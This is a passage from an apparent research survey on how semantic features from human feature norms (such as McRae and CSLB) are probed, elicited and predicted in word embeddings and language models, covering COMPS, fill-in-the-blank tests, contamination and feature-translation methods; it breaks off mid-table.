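A more demanding test pairs each concept that has the feature with a similar one that lacks it. *Towards interpretable, data-derived distributional meaning representations for reasoning* (Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen, 2019) proposed this approach, with *seagull* and *penguin* as an example for flying. *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning* (Sommerauer, 2022) then tested 21 features in word2vec embeddings trained on Wikipedia, on Google News, and on the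 Gigaword collection of news text.

The study compared each feature with made-up features based only on similarity. Sommerauer built each made-up feature by picking a random word from the real feature's dataset, then repeatedly adding the nearest neighbour of the last word until there were as many words as real positives. Seven features scored higher than these controls in all three embeddings: flying, laying eggs, having wings, having wheels, being juicy, being square and being used in cooking. Nine never scored higher, including red, blue, green and black.

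"Is dangerous" scored higher than its control only in the Wikipedia embeddings. It scored lower in the Google News embeddings, which the 2018 study used. This weakens the earlier result but doesn't overturn it, because the control is very hard to beat. The words in a chain are close together by design, so a feature spread over many categories can score lower than the control even if the vectors contain some information about it.

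The individual errors are more revealing. Sommerauer looked at test words whose nearest neighbour in the training data had the opposite label. A probe that simply copied the nearest neighbour's label would get all of these wrong. These are the results for the Wikipedia embeddings:

| Feature | Correct when the neighbour has the opposite label | Correct when the neighbour has the same label |
|---|---|---|
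| used in cooking | 14 of 16 | 40 of 46 |
| is yellow | 7 of 12 | 26 of 32 |
| is dangerous | 7 of 14 | 27 of 28 |
| can fly | 5 of 12 | 33 of 36 |
| is red | 16 of 29 | 28 of 31 |

The probe for flying was right about *puffin*, whose nearest neighbour was *penguin*, but wrong about *duck*, whose nearest neighbour was *rabbit*. In the Gigaword embeddings, the probe for danger was right about only 1 of 10 words whose nearest neighbour differed on that feature.

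Small datasets don't fully explain these errors. Sommerauer also trained probes to separate words for women, such as *actress* and *nun*, from other words for people, using sets of the same sizes. For 13 of the 20 sets, these probes correctly classified at least 80% of the words whose nearest neighbour had the opposite label.

Sommerauer concludes that the probes probably learned fine-grained categories. An analysis of the text used to build two of the embeddings supported this conclusion. *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning* states in its summary that the vectors seem to reflect that a lemon is a citrus fruit, but probably not that it is yellow.

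The result of this check depends on how researchers measure similarity, because a probe that handles the difficult negatives chosen by one measure may fail on those chosen by another. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) used two measures to select negatives. The first, based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, ranked *bee* above *penguin* in similarity to *bird*. The second, based on a language model's vectors, ranked *headlight* above *sled* in similarity to *vehicle*.

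### Changing the network's vectors

All the checks so far concern information that a researcher can decode from the vectors, but the network may not use that information. For example, a layer might contain one number that tracks whether something is food and another that tracks sweetness, while the later layers use only the first. A probe would recover sweetness perfectly, but the sweetness number would have no effect on the network's output.

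To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the vectors and see what happens to its behaviour. One way is to remove the direction that the probe relies on. If w contains the probe's weights, the new vector is:

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

After this change, w · x′ is zero for every concept, so the probe gives them all the same answer. The researcher then lets the network continue from x′. If a language model gets worse at saying which foods are sweet, but no worse at saying which are edible or green, that is strong evidence that it used the direction for sweetness. If it gets worse at everything about food, the direction probably represented the category. Removing a random direction as a control helps rule out general damage.

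*RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether one fact in a model's representation can be changed without changing others, though it uses facts about entities rather than norm features. *SAEBench* (2025), which includes a version of the test for sparse autoencoders, gives an example in which researchers transfer part of the model's representation of *Tokyo* into its representation of *Paris*. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. A version for norms could transfer part of the representation of *sled* into that of *car* and check whether the model no longer attributes wheels to a car but still classifies it as a vehicle.

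Rodriguez and colleagues came closer to addressing the category confound. They asked four language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. The word is invented, so the models could not rely on facts about the feature. Their answers matched category membership for 79% to 90% of pairs, but also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was measured from people's choices.

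The researchers then used a method that learns which directions in a model's vectors control an answer. The directions they found reflected both category membership and similarity, so even a change to the vectors that reliably alters the model's answers may not separate "is a bird" from "resembles a bird".

A failed intervention doesn't prove that the network ignores the feature, because the network may store the same information in other directions. A large change can also produce vectors that the network would never compute itself, which may be enough to make its output worse. Static word embeddings have no behaviour to observe, so testing them this way requires a system that uses them.

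### When relying on correlated features is not an error

These checks can go too far. People organise concepts partly by correlated features. If a category is largely a bundle of such features, as Rubinstein and colleagues suggest, removing everything that correlates with it would remove much of the concept's content.

People also rely on similarity when they reason about new features. Rodriguez and colleagues describe experiments in which Sloman (1998) told people that birds had an unfamiliar property. The participants were more willing to extend it to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. A network does something similar when it infers that an animal has wings from its general resemblance to birds.

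This is a good defence of two kinds of claim. If a study claims only that researchers can predict a new word's features from its vector, it doesn't matter whether the prediction relies on the category. The defence also works for claims that a network groups concepts roughly as people do, since those groups consist of correlated features.

A high probe score alone doesn't show that a vector encodes sweetness separately from being a fruit or a dessert. Comparing scores also doesn't establish which types of feature a network represents best, because parts may score higher than colours only because they follow categories more closely. People also know exceptions to the correlations between features and categories, such as that a penguin is a bird that can't fly. A probe that has learned only the category would wrongly predict that penguins fly.

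## Testing a language model by asking it about features

Researchers can also test a language model without training a probe. They turn entries from the norms into sentences or questions and record how the model completes or answers them. The norms supply only the test items and the correct answers, so the method works even for a feature with a single positive concept.

Another advantage is that the sentence names the feature, so it can test two features separately even when they apply to the same concepts. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) point out in *COMPS* that "is an animal" and "can breathe" apply to exactly the same concepts in their data. Probes for the two would therefore get identical scores, even if a model had learned much more about one than the other. The drawback of using sentences is that each result depends on the wording as well as on what the model represents.

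| Format | Example | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | Most balloons are ___. | a listed feature is among the model's top guesses |
| Sentence pair | A robin can fly. / A penguin can fly. | "can fly" is more probable after "robin" |
| Direct question | Are alligators ectothermic? | the model answers "yes" |

### Filling in the blank

BERT (2018) learned by predicting hidden words in text, so it can fill in a blank without further training. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* tests it on 509 McRae nouns that have at least one adjective among their features, such as "is round" for a balloon. BERT gets a noun right if its ten most probable words include any of the adjectives listed for that noun (3.1 on average).

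The larger version of BERT got 287 nouns right (56.4%) with "most balloons are ___", the best of eleven wordings. The smaller version got 222 right (43.6%) with its best wording, "balloons are usually ___". These figures are slightly too high, because the study used the same nouns to choose the best wordings. But the norms also leave out many acceptable answers. McRae participants listed "knitted" and "colourful" for *mittens*, so guesses such as "thick" and "red" counted as wrong.

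The study also hid the first word of sentences such as "all apples are red". BERT ranked "all" no higher for adjectives that apply to most or all members of a kind than for adjectives that apply to only some. It seems to have learned which adjectives go with a noun better than it learned how widely they apply.

In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020) reversed the task. They gave models the features of a CSLB concept and left the concept blank, starting with the feature the most people had listed and adding one at a time. For "A ___ has fur", the top guesses from RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, were *dog*, *cat* and *fox*. After eight features, including "is brown" and "lives in woods", its top guess was *bear*.

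The guesses are scored by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct concept in the model's list. A correct first guess scores 1, and a correct concept in tenth place scores 0.1. The larger RoBERTa scored 0.23 over 266 concepts when given one feature. Given ten features, the four models scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.85.

Perceptual features helped the models less than functional or encyclopaedic ones did. This is weak evidence that the models lacked perceptual knowledge, because perceptual features also rule out fewer answers. The average perceptual feature applied to about six CSLB concepts, compared with about three for the average non-perceptual feature.

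The models did worse when they had to supply the features. For "Everyone knows that a bear has ___", RoBERTa's most probable words were "teeth", "claws" and "eyes". "Fur", which 27 people had listed, was not among its top five. Even for correct answers, RoBERTa's probabilities correlated with production frequency at only 0.11 to 0.39, depending on how the sentence began. Some models also gave the same answer for many different concepts. Both versions of BERT completed almost every "made of" sentence with "wood", so their correct answer for *ladder* depended little on the word "ladder".

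### Word frequency, and adding photographs

In *Visualizing the Obvious*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) gave models a fixed list of adjectives to rank instead of a blank to fill in. For each of the 509 McRae nouns, a model ranked the 209 adjectives that people had listed for any of the nouns. Yang and colleagues also ranked the adjectives by how often each came directly before the noun in a large collection of text. The last column below comes from a separate test with 109 objects and 11 colours.

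| Method | First adjective was listed | At least one of the top five was listed | Correct colour ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pair frequency | 23.4% | 65.2% | 44.0% |
| BERT (large) | 27.3% | 60.3% | 44.0% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 24.6% | 63.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-2 (large) | 22.0% | 60.7% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3 | 37.9% | 61.5% | 74.3% |

Counting word pairs placed a listed adjective in the top five more often than any language model did. A correct answer from BERT may therefore mean only that it has learned common phrases. GPT-3, from 2020, had a clear advantage on first choices and on colours. Because it learned from text alone, its colour score suggests that earlier models' poor colour results did not reflect a fixed limit on what can be learned from text.

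To add visual information, Yang and colleagues used CLIP to compare web photographs of the noun with phrases such as "an object with the property of red". They then combined its ranking with a language model's:

combined rank = (1 − c) × language model's rank + c × CLIP's rank

Here c is how concrete the adjective is, from 0 to 1. If c is 0.8, CLIP's rank counts four times as much as the language model's. CLIP did better on perceptual adjectives and the language models on abstract ones, and the combination beat both. This approach works well on the norms because they include both perceptual adjectives, such as "tall" and "fluffy", and abstract ones, such as "intelligent" and "expensive".

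None of these models is recent, and no study on arXiv seems to have repeated the tests with current ones. The numbers are best treated as historical results, but the comparison with word-pair frequency would be just as useful for a new model.

### Comparing two sentences

COMPS is a set of 49,280 sentence pairs. In each pair, the same feature follows two different concepts, only one of which has it. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the feature after each concept:

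margin = log p(feature | correct concept) − log p(feature | wrong concept)

The model gets a pair right if the margin is positive. For example, GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, gave "has hooves" a score of −3.83 after "A horse" and −4.96 after "A dog", so it got this pair right. Both sentences end in the same phrase, so a common phrase gives the model no advantage. Features can also be several words long, whereas a blank for BERT holds only one.

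Misra and colleagues took the features from CSLB, but it omits so many features that concepts actually have that many sentences meant to be false would have been true. Participants had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, and "has teeth" for 45 of the 67 concepts that have teeth. The team therefore added missing labels by hand, working across 521 concepts and 3,645 features.

They also varied how similar the wrong concept was to the correct one. For *zebra* and "has striped patterns", the wrong concepts were:

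- *horse*, the closest in a hierarchy of categories
- *deer*, which shares the most features
- *giraffe*, which has the most similar GloVe vector
- *bat*, a random choice

This addresses the category problem that affects probes. A model that represents a zebra only as a large mammal can reject a bottle, but not a horse. The 22 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, did much better on random pairs than on similar ones, by as much as 25 percentage points. Guessing would score 50% on either kind of pair. The worst model scored 71% on random pairs, and the best score on any kind of similar pair was 76%. GPT-J chose the right concept over all four wrong ones 53% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

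By the same strict measure, the best model for each feature type scored 71% on taxonomic features, 57% on functional, 50% on visual, 48% on encyclopaedic and 43% on other perceptual features. Taxonomic features were the easiest, as they are for probes. But the gap between perceptual features and the other attributive ones was small, and Misra and colleagues suggest that missing labels exaggerated it in earlier work.

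### Whether a new word inherits features

COMPS also includes sentences about invented words. If a model knows that robins fly, and reads that a wug is a robin, it should expect a wug to fly. A harder version adds a distractor, a second invented word for the wrong concept. These are the average accuracies of the 22 models on animals:

| Sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A robin / penguin can fly. | 67.1% |
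| A wug is a robin / penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug / dax can fly. | 59.2% |
| A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug / dax can fly. | 47.2% |

In the second row, a model can succeed just by associating "robin" with "fly". That association doesn't help when there is a distractor, because both versions mention the robin and the penguin. The model has to keep track of which invented word refers to which bird.

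Models that read from left to right did especially badly when the distractor came last, because they tended to attach the feature to the most recent invented word. GPT-J's accuracy fell to about 24%, well below chance. On a smaller sample, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models got about 90% right without a distractor but also fell below chance when it came last. Misra and colleagues didn't test people on these sentences, so it is unclear how much the distractor would confuse them.

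A model that has learned that robins fly may still fail the distractor test because the prompt did not make the task clear. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) checked this by giving 12 models up to six worked examples each, with and without instructions. The models had up to 13 billion parameters and included Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

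If the first invented word is always correct in the worked examples, a model can learn to choose the first word. The researchers therefore tested each set of examples on items where the positional rule gives the right answer and on items where it gives the wrong one. Most models were still at chance without examples, but with them they learned to handle the original sentences and did about as well on invented words as on real animals.

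The researchers then reworded the same items as a question, "Which one of them has a flat tail?", and the model had to answer with one of the invented words. Several models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, now followed the positional rule and failed when that rule gave the wrong answer. Mistral and Gemma 2 stayed above chance. So did the four instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, though one of them still strongly preferred the first word. These 2024 models seem to be the newest with published COMPS results, so the failures of GPT-J and GPT-3 are weak evidence about current systems.

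Rodriguez and colleagues also had models judge whether corgis are "daxable" if dogs are, and they added a control. In some questions the two halves mentioned different invented properties, for example that birds are daxable and that robins "have feps". The correct answer to these questions is "no" however similar the two concepts are, and the models gave it 83% to 98% of the time, so they were not just answering "yes" to related words.

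### Asking questions and requesting lists

Models that follow instructions can do the same tasks as participants in a norming study. Suresh and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list the features of 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools, five times each, which gave 580 features. They then asked whether each feature was true of each concept. The "yes" answers raised the number of positive cells in the concept-by-feature table from 786 to 7,845, or 45% of the table. That share is high for a table split evenly between animals and tools, so GPT-3 may have answered "yes" too often.

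GPT-3 also chose which of two words was closer to a third, and rated the similarity of every pair of words. The table shows how much of the variance in distances between concepts GPT-3's answers shared with people's:

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices among three words | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Similarity ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

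Suresh and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 may lack a stable conceptual core, because its answers imply different structures in different tasks. But most of the instability comes from the ratings. The structures estimated from GPT-3's features and choices shared 72% of their variance, as much as the least similar pair of human estimates. The structure estimated from its ratings shared less than half its variance with either. GPT-3 may instead have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The test also covers only two very different groups, reptiles and tools, so much of the agreement between people's answers could come from separating one group from the other.

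More recent models use rating scales much better. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, gave eight models, including GPT-4o and small open models, the same questions that people had answered for the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. Instead of taking only the model's most likely answer, they used the average weighted by probability:

rating = Σ r × p(r)

Here r runs over the points of the scale and p(r) is the model's probability for each. GPT-4o matched people's ratings best overall, but every model matched them less closely on the six Lancaster senses than on Glasgow scales such as concreteness. The models also differed widely from each other: people gave *lemon* 4.45 out of 5 for taste, GPT-4o gave it 4.49, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters gave it 0.01. Models that could also process images had no clear advantage on vision.

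The broadest recent comparison, a 2026 study by Chlapanis and colleagues, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns and repeated the task ten times, following the instructions from an earlier study with people. A language model then sorted the answers into four types: sensory and motor, internal states and emotion, social, and verbal association. For *art*, "awe" would be an internal state, and "a painting" would be sensory because people can see it.

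For each type of property, the researchers correlated its share of the properties listed for a word in people's answers with its share in the model's answers. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models were not reliably better. In a second experiment with 236 abstract words, the best result was 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. The models' answers referred to emotions and internal states less than people's did and contained more verbal associations. They were also much more similar to one another than to people's answers.

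Neither translation nor the sorting explains the gap. The first human study was in German, so the models saw translations, but the second experiment apparently needed no translation and had a similar result. In the sorting, replacing the language model's labels with human ones for three of the models changed the average correlation by only 0.014.

When the same 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, the best reached an average correlation of 0.76, close to the 0.89 estimated for people. Larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't draw on it as people do when listing properties freely. This is plausible, but the two correlations aren't directly comparable. The rated nouns include concrete ones, and predicting that *lemon* scores higher than *justice* for taste is much easier than predicting differences among abstract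 nouns.

The study shows that a model's feature list for an abstract concept is a poor substitute for a human one, even when the same model gives good ratings. It doesn't show that a 2026 model would fail to list the features of a canary, because it measures the types of properties people list, not whether individual features are true.

### How wording changes the result

Small changes in wording matter most when many kinds of word could fill the blank. When Weir and colleagues removed "Everyone knows that" from their sentences, RoBERTa's score for "has" features fell by almost 0.3 from 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the opening phrase, RoBERTa probably fills "a bear has ___" with words such as "arrived". For "is a" features, the shorter sentences worked slightly better on average. The article also affects the answer, since "A ___ buzzes" favours *bee* and "An ___ buzzes" favours *insect*.

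Results from sentence pairs vary less with wording. In COMPS, changing "a wug is a robin" to "a wug is a type of robin" left 90% of the models' choices the same. Replacing words like "wug" with random strings left 80% the same, or about 73% when there was a distractor. With only two options, unrelated answers would agree about half the time, so 73% means that many individual choices depended on the invented word. Rodriguez and colleagues found that changing the invented property in half of their questions altered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

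*Latent Taxonomies* (2026), which studies how models learn to extend invented properties during training, found comparisons between whole property phrases unreliable. It instead used the same invented verb in both sentences and compared only the adverbs that followed, which had the same number of tokens. This also reduced the influence of invented names that resemble real words, such as "cokol", which is close to the Czech word for falcon.

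A study that uses only one wording can't separate what the model knows from how it responds to that wording. It is safer to choose the wording using some concepts and report results on others, as Yang and colleagues did with 50 separate nouns. It is also safer to report the range of scores across reasonable wordings and include a word-frequency baseline.

### When the norms may be in the training data

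The McRae norms have been public since 2005 and the CSLB norms since 2013, so a language model's training text may include them. Research papers repeat many of the entries, so some might remain in the training data even if the original files were removed.

None of the studies in this section tests whether a model has seen the norms it is compared with. The nearest check is in COMPS, where Misra and colleagues repeated the test with random strings because they worried that "wug" appears in training text, often as the name of a bird-like creature.

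Contamination would probably be most serious for ratings, because a model could reproduce the published number. GPT-4o's rating of 4.49 for the taste of *lemon* could come from general knowledge of lemons or from the Lancaster file, and one word isn't enough to tell which. Larger models may also give better ratings partly because they memorise more. The distractor sentences in COMPS are much less vulnerable, since knowing the CSLB entry for *robin* doesn't reveal which invented word refers to the robin.

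The models probably didn't simply copy human answers in free listing. The data from both human studies of abstract words were public, yet no model came close to reproducing them. But a model may have been trained on data that it doesn't repeat when asked, so the human data could still have had a smaller influence.

Researchers could test for contamination by collecting new answers from people for the same words with the same instructions. If a model matches the published norms clearly better than an equally large new sample, it has probably learned details of the published set. Researchers can also ask the model to continue rows from the original file. A correct continuation would be strong evidence of memorisation, but a model may fail this test even if the file was in its training data.

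### When a probe and an answer disagree

Suppose a probe correctly predicts from a model's vectors that a sled has no wheels, but the model answers "yes" when asked whether a sled has wheels. The probe may have learned a category, such as things used on snow, from vectors that contain nothing specific about wheels. Or the vectors may contain information about wheels that the model doesn't use for this question. The wording of the question may also have caused the error.

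When a probe finds a feature but the model answers wrongly about it, the first step is to ask again with different wordings and with sentence pairs, since this takes little effort. If the model still answers wrongly, the probe should be put through the stricter tests with similar concepts. If the probe passes, we can conclude that the information can be read from the vectors but doesn't reach the answer in this task. Only changing the vectors can show whether the model uses the information elsewhere.

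In the study by Chlapanis and colleagues, some autoencoder units matched human ratings better than the models' own answers did, which is a disagreement of this kind. Picking the best unit inflates its match, so a fairer test would choose units using one set of words and compare them with the models' answers on another set.

Conversely, the model can answer correctly when the probe fails. The probe may have had too few positive examples or used the wrong layer, or the information may not be encoded linearly. A probe also usually receives only the vector for *sled*, while a question gives the model both "sled" and "wheels" and several layers in which to combine them. The model may therefore work out the answer without storing "has no wheels" in the vector for *sled*.

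A correct answer can also mislead if the model answers "yes" to every question or gives "wood" for every material. Each question needs a counterpart with the opposite answer, preferably about a similar concept. If the model correctly distinguishes sleds from carts across several wordings, the failed probe shows only that this probe could not extract the difference from these vectors.

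## Building interpretable models on norm features

Researchers can use norm features to build models as well as to test them. Like any concept bottleneck model, a model built this way first translates a network's vector into scores on named features, then uses only those scores to choose an answer. Most of the translation studies below use the McRae norms or CSLB, while the best-known classifiers that carry out both steps use ratings.

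### Translating a vector into feature scores

A separate probe for each feature could do the translation, but most features have too few positive concepts to train one. Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark (2015), in *From distributional semantics to feature norms*, instead predicted all the production frequencies together, using partial least squares regression. This method looks for patterns in the word vectors that vary together with patterns in the features. For example, one pattern in the vectors might separate animals from tools and match a group of features such as "has legs" and "eats". Rosenfeld and Erk set out the calculation:

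X = TPᵀ, Y = UQᵀ, U = Tβ

Each row of X is a concept's word vector, and each row of Y contains its production frequencies. T and U record how strongly each concept shows each pattern, and the method chooses them to have the highest possible covariance. P and Q link the patterns to the original columns. A regression then finds the weights β that predict U from T. For a new word with vector x, the predicted features are:

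f(x) = xPβQᵀ

Făgărășan and colleagues used 50 patterns, so all 2,526 predicted scores depend on just 50 numbers.

The regression was trained on 400 McRae concepts and tested on 138 others. For 44% to 50% of the test concepts, the real row in the norms was among the 20 rows most similar to the predicted one, depending on the word vectors and the form of the feature table, compared with 3.7% for a random ranking. The correct row came first for less than 4%. The regression often finds the right kind of concept without identifying the exact one. For example, the prediction for *sparrow* was closest to *starling*, *finch* and *partridge*, with *sparrow* fourth.

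They also measured how highly each prediction ranked the features that people had listed. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if every listed feature ranks above every unlisted one, and the best version reached 0.37. Some apparent errors were true features that nobody had listed, such as "lives in water" for *seaweed*. But the regression also predicted that seaweed swims, probably because the predicted row was closest to those of *shrimp*, *perch*, *trout* and *salmon*.

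*Feature2Vec* works in the opposite direction. It gives every feature its own vector in the same space as the GloVe word vectors. The feature vectors start out random, and training adjusts them to make this quantity as large as possible while the word vectors stay fixed:

Σ log σ(v_f · v_c) + (1/20) Σ log σ(−v_f · v_c)

Here v_c is a concept's word vector, v_f is a feature's vector, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The left-hand sum covers concept-feature pairs listed in the norms and grows when the vectors for a pair, such as *duck* and "has feathers", point in similar directions. The right-hand sum covers randomly chosen features, 20 for every listed pair, and grows when the concept and feature vectors point in opposite directions. Dividing by 20 limits the influence of the random pairs, some of which are true but unlisted.

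To predict a word's features, the program ranks all the feature vectors by the angle between them and the word's vector. If people listed 13 features for a concept, the test counts how many of those 13 are among the program's top 13. The table gives the average percentage:

| Method | McRae, training concepts | McRae, new concepts | CSLB, training concepts | CSLB, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
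| Partial least squares, 50 patterns | 49.5 | 31.7 | 50.6 | 40.3 |
| Partial least squares, 120 patterns | 68.7 | 33.0 | 65.4 | 40.7 |
| Feature2Vec | 90.7 | 35.3 | 90.3 | 44.3 |

Feature2Vec outscores the better regression model by more than 20 points on the training concepts but by only two to four points on new ones, so most of its advantage comes from fitting the training data more closely. For a new McRae concept with 13 features, it correctly predicts about five. The study includes no baseline that always predicts the most common features, so it is unclear how much of this success depends on the specific word.

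For *kingfisher*, which was not among the training concepts, the ten highest-ranked CSLB features were:

- has wings
- does fly
- has a beak
- has feathers
- is a bird
- does eat
- has a tail
- does swim
- has legs
- does lay eggs

This describes a bird well but leaves out the kingfisher's bright colours and the fact that it catches fish. For *dragon*, which is not in CSLB, the top ten included both "is big/large" and "is small". The program ranks each feature separately, so it cannot rule out contradictions.

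### Spreading features between similar words

Features can also pass directly from known words to similar new ones. Rosenfeld and Erk describe a method by Johns and Jones (2012) that predicts the value of a feature for a new word e from its values for known concepts c:

v(e) = Σ v(c) × cos(c, e)^λ

The cosine measures how similar two word vectors are. Suppose *dog* has a cosine of 0.8 with *cat* and 0.4 with *truck*. The features of *cat* then count twice as much as those of *truck* if λ is 1, and 32 times as much if λ is 5.

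Label propagation extends this idea to a large graph of words, many of them without known features. Features spread from labelled words to their close neighbours, then to more distant ones. One version, modified adsorption, stops features from spreading to very unfamiliar words or to words that already have enough features. Rosenfeld and Erk made the first systematic comparison of such methods and found that label propagation did best.

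This result fits Herasimchyk and colleagues' argument that such predictions mostly reflect which concepts lie near each other, because label propagation uses no other information from the vectors. Label propagation can still be a fair way to compare networks, since it measures how well each one groups concepts with similar features.

*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (Sullivan, 2025) uses the McRae feature norms to test GFoLDS, a language model that processes graphs of a sentence's logical structure instead of its text. Sullivan hid the features of 50 concepts at a time and predicted them from the remaining concepts. The average rank correlation between predicted and real features was 0.205 for GFoLDS, against 0.167 and 0.134 for two sizes of BERT trained on the same Wikipedia sentences. This suggests that GFoLDS learns more from a given amount of text.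 The original BERT models, which had about 6.5 times as much training data, scored higher, at 0.247 and 0.241.

The low correlations are partly due to the measure. An average McRae concept has about 13 features out of 2,526. A method that gives every feature a different score reaches a correlation of only about 0.13 even if it ranks those 13 above all the others, because the unlisted features all tie at zero in the norms but not in the prediction. A method that predicts many exact zeros can score higher.

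Averaging over words can also make a translation look better than it is. Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023), in *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese*, collected Binder-style ratings of 535 Mandarin words on 68 features and predicted them from static word embeddings. They correlated the predicted and real ratings across the 68 features of each word, and their best regression averaged 0.70. But regressions on random vectors reached up to 0.51 on this measure. Some features probably get high ratings for most words, so a regression can predict the average profile without any information about the word.

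When Qiu and colleagues instead compared words on each feature, the best correlation was 0.49 and random vectors scored about zero. This comparison is the more useful test for an interpretable model, because the model's users will rely on individual features.

### Features of words in context

A model trained to predict norm features for whole words can also describe a single use of a word. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* uses up to 200 sentences for each word in the norms and sorts BERT's vectors for the word into five groups, which roughly correspond to different uses. It trains several methods to predict the word's features from these groups, then applies them to individual occurrences.

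BERT had no clear advantage over GloVe for whole words. With partial least squares, BERT's best average precision on McRae features was 0.34, and GloVe's was 0.33. BERT's benefit is that it can distinguish between different uses of a word. The researchers removed the McRae norms' 20 ambiguous words, such as *hose*, from training and then predicted the features of each meaning from sentences. The average precision was 0.50, which is higher than for whole words, but the two tests use different words and aren't directly comparable.

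Label propagation generally did badly at distinguishing word senses. It finds the stored vector closest to the new occurrence and returns that vector's features. BERT's vectors for one word are usually similar, so different senses often received the same features.

The researchers also looked at five uses of *fire*. For each one, they picked out the features whose predicted scores were furthest above the average for the other four. These are three of the lists based on McRae features:

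| Use of *fire* | Most distinctive predicted features |
|---|---|
| artillery fire | a weapon, used for killing, made of metal, is loud, used for war |
| cooking or a cosy fire | found in kitchens, used for cooking, requires gas, an appliance, is hot |
| destructive fire | different colours, a mammal, made of paper, made of cement, explodes |

The first two lists make sense because the McRae norms include similar concepts, such as guns and ovens. The norms include nothing like a burning building, but the regression ranks the available features anyway. Făgărășan and colleagues had the same problem with *love*, whose top predictions were "an animal", "made of metal" and "is sharp". A translation should come with a warning when a word is far from every concept in the norms. The Buchanan norms, which include verbs and abstract words, gave more sensible features for the destructive fire, such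 as "destroy" and "break".

Another experiment compared "a beautiful three days" with "three beautiful days". Linguists have argued that the first, unusual word order presents the days as a single unit. In 1,000 such sentences, the features that the unusual order raised most were "measure", "one", "green", "unit" and "grow". "Measure", "one" and "unit" support the linguists' account, but "green" and "grow" have no obvious explanation. The method can suggest a difference in meaning, but picking out only the features that make sense after seeing the results would overstate the evidence.

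*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) gets feature scores in context by prompting language models instead of translating vectors. Four open models rate how strongly each of the 65 Binder dimensions applies to a word in its sentence, from 0 to 6, and *SCRIBE* averages their ratings. For example, *knife* should score higher on harm in "he cut himself with a knife" than in a sentence about chopping vegetables. For isolated words, the averages correlated at 0.77 with the published Binder ratings, higher than any of the four models alone.

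To test the effect of context, they had a language model write sentences that should weaken or strengthen a particular dimension of a word. Then 921 people rated 323 combinations of a word and a dimension, with and without these sentences:

| Average rating | Weakening sentence | No sentence | Strengthening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.67 | 3.23 | 4.23 |
| SCRIBE | 1.58 | 2.18 | 3.54 |

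SCRIBE's ratings were lower than people's, but they changed in the right direction. Their correlations with people's ratings were 75% to 81% of the maximum possible given the disagreement between raters. The models are unlikely to have memorised people's ratings, because Kolling and colleagues collected them for the study. However, the model that wrote the sentences was also one of the four raters, which may have made the intended changes easier for SCRIBE to detect.

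SCRIBE produces readable scores for any text, so researchers can use them as inputs to another model. Kolling and colleagues used them to predict brain activity in seven people who listened to stories, and scores for words in context predicted it better than scores for isolated words. But the scores are answers to questions and don't show what the vectors inside any of the four language models contain, whereas a translation of those vectors might.

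### From feature scores to a decision

Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009), in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, described the two steps in a general form:

H(x) = L(S(x))

S translates the input x into feature scores, and L finds the class whose row of features matches them best. In their example, the features are being furry, having a tail, breathing underwater, being carnivorous and being slow, so the row for *dog* is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The model is capable of zero-shot learning, which means it can predict a class that was absent from its training examples, as long as the table has a row for that class.

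The inputs were brain scans of nine people thinking about 60 concrete nouns, not vectors from a neural network. The researchers trained a regression on 58 of the nouns to predict the answers to 218 questions about each one, such as "can you hold it?". They then used it to identify which of the two remaining nouns a scan belonged to. Average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced the 218 answers with counts of how often each noun occurs near 5,000 common words, accuracy fell to 69.7%.

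The 218 questions resemble norm features, but the researchers chose them. Online workers answered each one with a rating from 1 to 5.

Animals with Attributes, a dataset of animal photographs that Lampert and colleagues published in 2009, also relies on ratings. Its table of 50 animals and 85 features comes from earlier psychology studies in which people rated how strongly each feature went with each animal. In *Max-Margin Zero-Shot Learning for Multi-class Classification*, Li and Guo (2015) group Lampert's and Palatucci's work with other methods that place a shared layer of features between the inputs and the classes.

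Silberer and colleagues started from what participants in the McRae study had listed, so their visual features are closer to norms in the strict sense. They trained image classifiers for these features, but *Feature2Vec* notes that the aim was mainly to connect word meanings to what things look like, rather than to name objects in photographs.

| Work | Source of the features | Input |
|---|---|---|
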